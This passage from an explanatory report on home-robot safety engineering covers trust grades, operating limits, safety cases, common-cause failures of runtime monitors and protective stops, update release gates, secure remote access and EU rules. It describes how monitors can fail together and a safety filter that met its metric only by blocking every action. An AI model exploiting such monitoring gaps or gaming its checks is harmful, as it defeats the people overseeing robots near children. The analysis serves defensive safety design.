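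An assessor can check whether these mechanisms exist, but the proposal sets no threshold for how well they must work. The hypothetical fleet's monitor catches 90% of failures and misses 20 a day. One assessor might accept this for T3, and another might reject it because the robot must recognise when it should no longer continue. Yang and colleagues leave such thresholds to standards for each field of use and state that their levels are not a certification scheme. Once a standard sets a threshold, the 3/n rule gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a robot meets it. Showing that a stop works at least 99% of the time takes about 300.

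*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* also finds the proposal only partly ready for practical use and says that it does not cover a robot's whole life cycle. The survey presents a competing framework and gives itself full marks in the same comparison, so its assessment is not impartial.

Even with thresholds, a company could raise a robot's grade by narrowing the claim. A robot might reach T4 for moving plastic plates in an empty room but only T1 for moving glasses near children. Yang and colleagues intend this, since a simple machine in a tightly controlled setting can deserve more confidence than a versatile one. But T4 is officially called "Highly Trustworthy", and a buyer who sees this on the box may apply it to everything the robot does. To avoid encouraging overtrust, the label would have to state which tasks, rooms and people the grade covers, in terms residents can compare with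 their own kitchens.

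## Safety requirements for the whole system

Before anyone can grade a robot, someone has to decide which tasks, rooms and people the grade will cover. These decisions set the robot's operating limits, which determine its other safety requirements. Engineers list what could hurt someone within those limits and decide which layer has to prevent each hazard. They also record how they will show that the layer works and who is responsible for it.

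### From operating limits to requirements

For the hypothetical fleet of 100 home robots, the operating limits might be level floors, no unguarded stairs, loads of up to one kilogram, nothing hot, and a top speed of 0.5 m/s. A limit helps only if someone can enforce it. The robot can measure its speed, but it cannot predict that a grandchild will visit for the weekend. A manual that rules out children would therefore shift the blame to the household without making the child any safer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires the European Commission to look beyond intended use and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when it assesses how dangerous a category of machine is.

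The list of hazards must include those created by the safety layers themselves. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misjudged the situation and made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. A home robot that retreats after contact could likewise drag a child whose sleeve has caught in the gripper. Robots can also cause harm indirectly. For example, a litter-collecting robot could pick up someone's medical supplies or knock over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*).

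Engineers then rate each hazard. The Machinery Regulation's criteria include how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and whether they can avoid it. Severity should reflect what the hardware can do, even if it rarely does it, because a learned policy might command any force the motors can deliver unless something else limits it. For example, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure, alleged in a lawsuit that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

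### A glass near a child

Suppose a robot is carrying a glass from the table to the dishwasher when a four-year-old runs in. The robot may hit the child, the child may grab the glass, or the glass may fall and leave shards on the floor. The best measure is to remove the hazard, for example by using plastic cups. But many families will keep their glasses, so the developer also needs to make the robot carry glass safely.

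A padded box with a lid on the robot's base would separate the glass from the child even if all the software failed. The arm would handle the glass outside the box only at the table and the dishwasher, where the plan check can require that nobody is within reach.

Driving more slowly gives the robot more time. At 0.25 m/s, with the same reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², it stops in 0.45 seconds, after travelling 8 centimetres. A child running towards it at 2 m/s covers 90 centimetres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect the child from about one metre away, compared with 1.6 metres at its normal speed.

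The tests need child-sized dummies, such as the two that Memmesheimer and colleagues built to represent a five-year-old. The standing dummy is a metre tall and narrows to 4.5 centimetres at the bottom, and the squatting one is a cylinder 50 centimetres tall. The developer can then assign the hazard to safety layers.

| Layer | Requirement | Test | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical barrier | No glass leaves the closed box | Ram the loaded box 300 times | Manufacturer |
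| Plan check | The arm lifts a glass only when nobody is within reach | Place dummies around the table, some half hidden | Software developer |
| Protective stop | A scanner with its own controller stops the robot when a child comes within a metre | Move dummies towards the robot at 2 m/s, 300 times, from all sides | Manufacturer |
| Runtime monitor | The robot detects a glass slipping in its gripper | Loosen the grip on purpose | Software developer |
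| Remote operator | No command can override the stop or the speed limit | Send such commands | Operating company |
| Record | Every contact and broken glass reaches the developer | Stage events and look for them in the log | Operating company |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The part about carrying the glass could look like this, with invented results:

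```
Claim:        While the robot drives with a glass on board, the glass
              cuts a child less than once in 1,000 days across the fleet.
Argument:     A cut requires a child close to the moving robot, a failed
              stop and a box that lets glass out.
Evidence:     1. Logs show at most 4 such encounters a day.
              2. 300 stops without a failure: at most 1% fail.
              3. 300 impacts without escaping glass: at most 1% let it out.
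Calculation:  4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0004 a day, or once in 2,500 days.
Assumptions:  The floor is dry. The lid is closed. A failed stop does not
              make the box more likely to open.
Open doubt:   The dummies move in straight lines, and children do not.
Review if:    A child is cut, encounters exceed 4 a day, or an update
              changes the speed, the brakes or the box.
```

The two 1% limits come from the 3/n rule. Each has a 5% chance of being too low, so the rate calculated from them has up to a 10% chance of being too low. This fragment of the safety case also leaves out the collision itself. With four encounters a day and a 1% failure rate, a child could run into a moving robot every 25 days on average, so the full safety case needs another branch with measured impact forces.

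Writing down each layer's assumptions helps developers find gaps between the layers. Zheng and colleagues observe that failures often emerge from the way modules interact, and recommend checking what each module assumes about the others. In this fragment, the stop assumes a dry floor, but no layer in the table is required to keep the robot off wet floors. Zheng and colleagues also want developers to document assumptions, fallback behaviour and known limits, and to keep revising this evidence while the robot is in use.

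### Why the layers cannot simply be multiplied

The riskiest assumption is that a failed stop doesn't affect the box. A shared cause, like the dirty lens in the earlier example, can dominate the result for the whole fleet.

Suppose 2 of the fleet's 200 daily failures are hazardous. The monitor misses 10% of them, or 0.2 a day. A separate protective function, such as the scanner's stop, fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two layers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 hazardous events a day get past both, or about one every 14 years.

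Now suppose that in 5% of the missed cases, whatever blinded the monitor also disables the protective function. This adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 events a day. The fleet then has an unprotected event about every 98 days, some 50 times as often as before. In general, with H hazardous failures a day, a share m that the monitor misses, a share β of the missed cases with a shared cause, and a failure rate q for the protective function otherwise, the number of unprotected events a day is

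H·m·(β + (1 − β)·q).

Making the protective function ten times more reliable would lower the result only from 0.0102 to 0.0100, because β is much larger than q. Halving β would lower it to 0.0052. A developer who buys a better scanner but powers it from the same supply as the monitor may therefore gain almost nothing.

The 5% is an assumption, and developers need evidence for their own value. To show that β is below 5%, they would need 60 cases, by the 3/n rule, in which the monitor missed a hazard and the protective function worked. The fleet's monitors miss one hazard every five days, so waiting for 60 would take 300 days. Developers can instead cause faults deliberately on a test robot, although this covers only the causes they think of.

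| Shared cause | How it can disable both layers | Remedy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare hides a child from the monitor and the stop | A second sensor of a different kind | Blind each sensor in turn |
| Power supply | A voltage drop restarts both computers | Separate supplies, and brakes that close without power | Lower the voltage while the robot drives |
| Network | The monitor and the stop command both depend on the home's Wi-Fi | A stop that works entirely on the robot | Cut the connection during a task |
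| Software update | One faulty file changes both | Separate releases for safety software | Install a damaged update on a test robot |
| Design assumption | Nobody thought of a crawling baby, so neither layer can detect one | Outside reviewers | Let outsiders stage events that the developers did not plan for |

The layers can also share the part that carries out the stop. The figure of 0.0002 holds only if the monitor always stops the robot when it detects a hazard. If the monitor and the protective function use the same brake, that brake must work every time a hazardous failure occurs. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, the fleet would have at least 0.002 unprotected events a day, ten times the figure for independent layers. A wheeled robot can have a second brake, but a humanoid that stops by crouching has no backup for its legs.

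### Requirements that a better model does not meet

A better model reduces H, the number of hazardous failures, but it does not solve problems such as worn brakes, stolen operator passwords or understaffed night shifts. Each of these needs its own requirement and test.

| Requirement | A measurable version | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent stopping | The robot stops even if its main computer fails | Freeze the computer at full speed, in every operating mode |
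| Bounded response time | The brakes engage within 0.2 seconds in the worst case | Overload and heat the processor, and record the slowest stop |
| Operator staffing and training | Operators answer 99% of urgent requests within a minute on every shift | Run unannounced drills, some with an operator missing |
| Secure remote access | Nobody can move a robot without a valid session | Hire attackers and give them a stolen password |
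| Controlled updates with rollback | No version reaches homes without passing fixed tests, and robots can return to the previous one | Submit versions that are worse on purpose |
| Maintenance | Braking from 0.5 m/s takes at most 0.15 metres | Fit worn brakes and check that the robot refuses to work |
| Incident reporting | Every injury and near miss reaches an investigator within a day | Stage incidents and count the reports |

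Some of these requirements are too strict to prove by testing alone. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. One of its grades, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Proving this by the 3/n rule would take three million hours without a failure, or 3,000 days for the whole fleet. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from data about the components and use tests mainly to find design mistakes.

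Updates are difficult to control because a retrained policy has no readable list of changes, and test results vary between sets of trials. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested two safeguards on simulated robot arms. The first, a release gate, compared each new version of a skill with the current one and rejected it if it performed worse. The gate stopped all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse, but also rejected 22.5% of the good ones. The second safeguard monitored performance after release so that the robot could return to the old version if performance dropped. It detected nine of 12 drops.

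If the hypothetical developer releases an update every 30 days, a gate like this would hold back nearly three good updates a year. The developer might be tempted to resubmit rejected versions. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the gate has to count the attempts.

The developer can also install each update on a few robots first. Suppose an update raises the share of hazardous tasks from 0.1% to 1%. If five robots perform a total of 100 tasks a day, the chance that none of their tasks is hazardous is 37% after one day and 5% after three. If a hazard appears, the developer can roll back to the old software, but Qin and colleagues warn that the surroundings may have changed since the developer trained that software. Rollback can also bring back an old security vulnerability, so the robot should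 accept only versions from a current list.

Secure access is especially important because an intruder could use a home robot's cameras and arms. If all 100 robots accept the same key, anyone who steals it can access the whole fleet. It is safer to issue a new key for each help request, valid for one robot and a few minutes. The limits on force and speed should be in hardware that nobody can change remotely, so that they still hold if an attacker takes control of the robot.

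*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions, and Sárosi found that safety standards lag behind the technology. These counts suggest that developers have less research to draw on for cybersecurity than for physical safety, though they don't show how well researchers understand each hazard.

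### From the laboratory to a public park

From 2023 to 2025, Memmesheimer and colleagues studied how to assess robots outside the laboratory. A panel of experts in robotics, human-robot interaction, safety and business held one workshop and evaluated three robots on site, each once under controlled conditions and once in public. The robots were a Pepper humanoid that recommended books in a library, an Angsa robot that picked up litter in a park, and an Adlatus machine that swept an underpass at Ulm's main station.

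Good results under controlled conditions did not always carry over to public settings. The sweeper removed all ten coffee spills in a closed-off part of the underpass, but in the public test seven months later it spread the coffee around. In a Munich park, the litter robot collected 16 of the 23 items that the panel had laid out on the grass. It missed the others mostly because it steered around people and passed by the litter near them. The robot's log listed 219 items for the same run, including litter that was already there and objects, such as rotten leaves, that the software misclassified as cigarette butts.

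The most useful finding for home robots from the safety tests was that the litter robot was more dangerous in a collision when a human operator controlled it remotely. The robot had a camera and a bumper, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. The camera detected the child dummies and other objects in most tests but missed the thin chrome leg of a grill. The panel therefore drove the robot into measuring devices to measure how hard it would hit someone. It normally drove at 0.3 m/s, but under remote control it drove faster and its impact force exceeded the acceptable level. The speed limit therefore has to apply in every operating mode.

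All three robots were commercial products, and both cleaning robots passed the emergency-stop test. The sweeper also stopped in front of a stair edge. But the panel did no safety tests in the public phase, reasoning that the robots had not changed. This reasoning is weak because the surroundings, which determine the hazards a robot meets, had changed. Memmesheimer and colleagues also write that the robots were under continuous development and that nobody systematically recorded the software versions, so readers cannot check whether the earlier safety results still applied.

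The panel had to adapt industrial tests, which assume healthy working adults who know the risks. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, no German safety standard applies to everyday encounters between robots and the public. They recommend a common procedure for choosing and documenting tests, rather than the same tests for every robot, and safety would be a mandatory part of it. Such a procedure suits machines as different as a sweeper and a book adviser. It also gives developers some influence over how their own robots are tested, so outside experts need the power to add tests.

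### The rules in late 2026

No single rule covers a home robot that runs on a learned policy, and several of the relevant rules are still changing. Standards are generally voluntary, but if the EU has recognised a standard for a particular law, a product that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

| Rule | What it covers | Status | Main gap for home robots |
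|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Industrial robots and their integration | Published | Does not cover homes |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | 2014 edition published, successor in the approval phase in June 2026 | The 2014 edition covers only personal care robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excludes homes |
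| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold or used in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Excludes some household appliances |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, among other uses | Duties for AI in products due by August 2028 | May not reach the policy that moves the robot |

The new edition of ISO 13482 matters most for homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes it as covering personal and commercial robots, including the conditions for physical contact with people. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025. *Robotics* (2024), from the German standards body DIN, explains that ISO 13482 complements ISO 10218, which applies only in industrial environments.

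Existing standards do not fully cover humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and that ISO 13482 excludes industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator, although a remotely steered humanoid can fall just as hard. DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

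The European Union's binding Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for the reliability of control systems, stopping, and protection against corruption. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, adds that a supervisor must be able to receive information remotely from autonomous mobile machines, and discusses how to stop them safely from a distance. A company that builds robots and uses them itself, for example to clean customers' homes, also counts as a manufacturer.

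However, the regulation may not apply to a robot that a family buys. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance, because the regulation doesn't define the term. The same robot would be harder to exclude if a cleaning company brought it to the home.

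The regulation also defines a substantial modification as a change, including a digital one, that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A planned monthly update to a learned policy may therefore fall outside the definition even if it makes the robot less safe, so developers need their own safety check before each release, whatever the law requires.

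The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and to let people oversee, override and stop them. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed how these requirements apply to robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an additional legal act, due by 2 August 2028, will add the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. This is meant to spare manufacturers two separate assessments. In the published amendments, the Council of the European Union (2026) states that laws for such product groups will adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include those on logs and human oversight.

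According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties also start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that remain directly under the AI Act. These products could include home robots that count as radio equipment, if radio equipment is still on the list. But AI in such a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as one that the machine could work without or that an ordinary part could replace. This definition fits a separate child detector, meant to catch the mistakes of the learned policy that moves the arm, better than it fits the policy itself. The duties on logs and oversight might therefore apply to the detector but not to the policy.

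### Delay and staged approval

Developers can object that such requirements keep useful robots from people who need them. Someone who can no longer bend down to load a dishwasher gets no help from a robot during its four years of trials, and may fall doing the work alone. The fixed costs of testing and documentation also take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's.

A badly chosen requirement can make a robot useless. Qin and colleagues built a safety filter that removed 98% to 100% of rule violations on five of six simulated tasks by discarding most of the robot's actions, so the robot never completed a task. The filter's acceptance test counted only violations, so a switched-off robot would have received a perfect score. Safety tests therefore need to record completed tasks as well.

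The objection is weaker for requirements such as an independent stop, a closed box and a secure connection, because developers can build and test these once for each type of robot. As with Simplex, they can then change the learned policy with less risk. The objection is strongest where regulators would demand proof that harm is extremely rare before the first sale, because only a large fleet in real homes can provide that proof.

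Staged approval avoids this deadlock by widening the operating limits as evidence accumulates. For the table-clearing robots, it could look like this:

| Stage | Operating limits | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test flats with dummies | The stop and the box pass their 300 trials |
| 2 | Homes without children, plastic dishes only | 30,000 tasks without harm, with complete reports |
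| 3 | Homes without children, glasses allowed | Trials with child dummies in furnished homes |
| 4 | Homes with children, glasses only in the box | Continuous review |

A stage without injuries does not show that the next one will be safe. By the 3/n rule, after n harmless tasks, another n could still injure three people on average, however large n is. Starting the next stage with only n/10 tasks lowers this to 0.3. Experience in homes without children is also weak evidence of safety around children, so the third stage ends with dummy trials.

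European law allows this approach to some extent. The July 2026 amendments let member states permit tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions. These states must set detailed rules, ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, and notify the Commission before the rules take effect. The rules could require the developer to return to an earlier stage after a serious event. For example, if a child gets hold of a glass in the fourth stage, every robot could go back to handling only plastic the same day, because only the operating limits would have to change, not the model.
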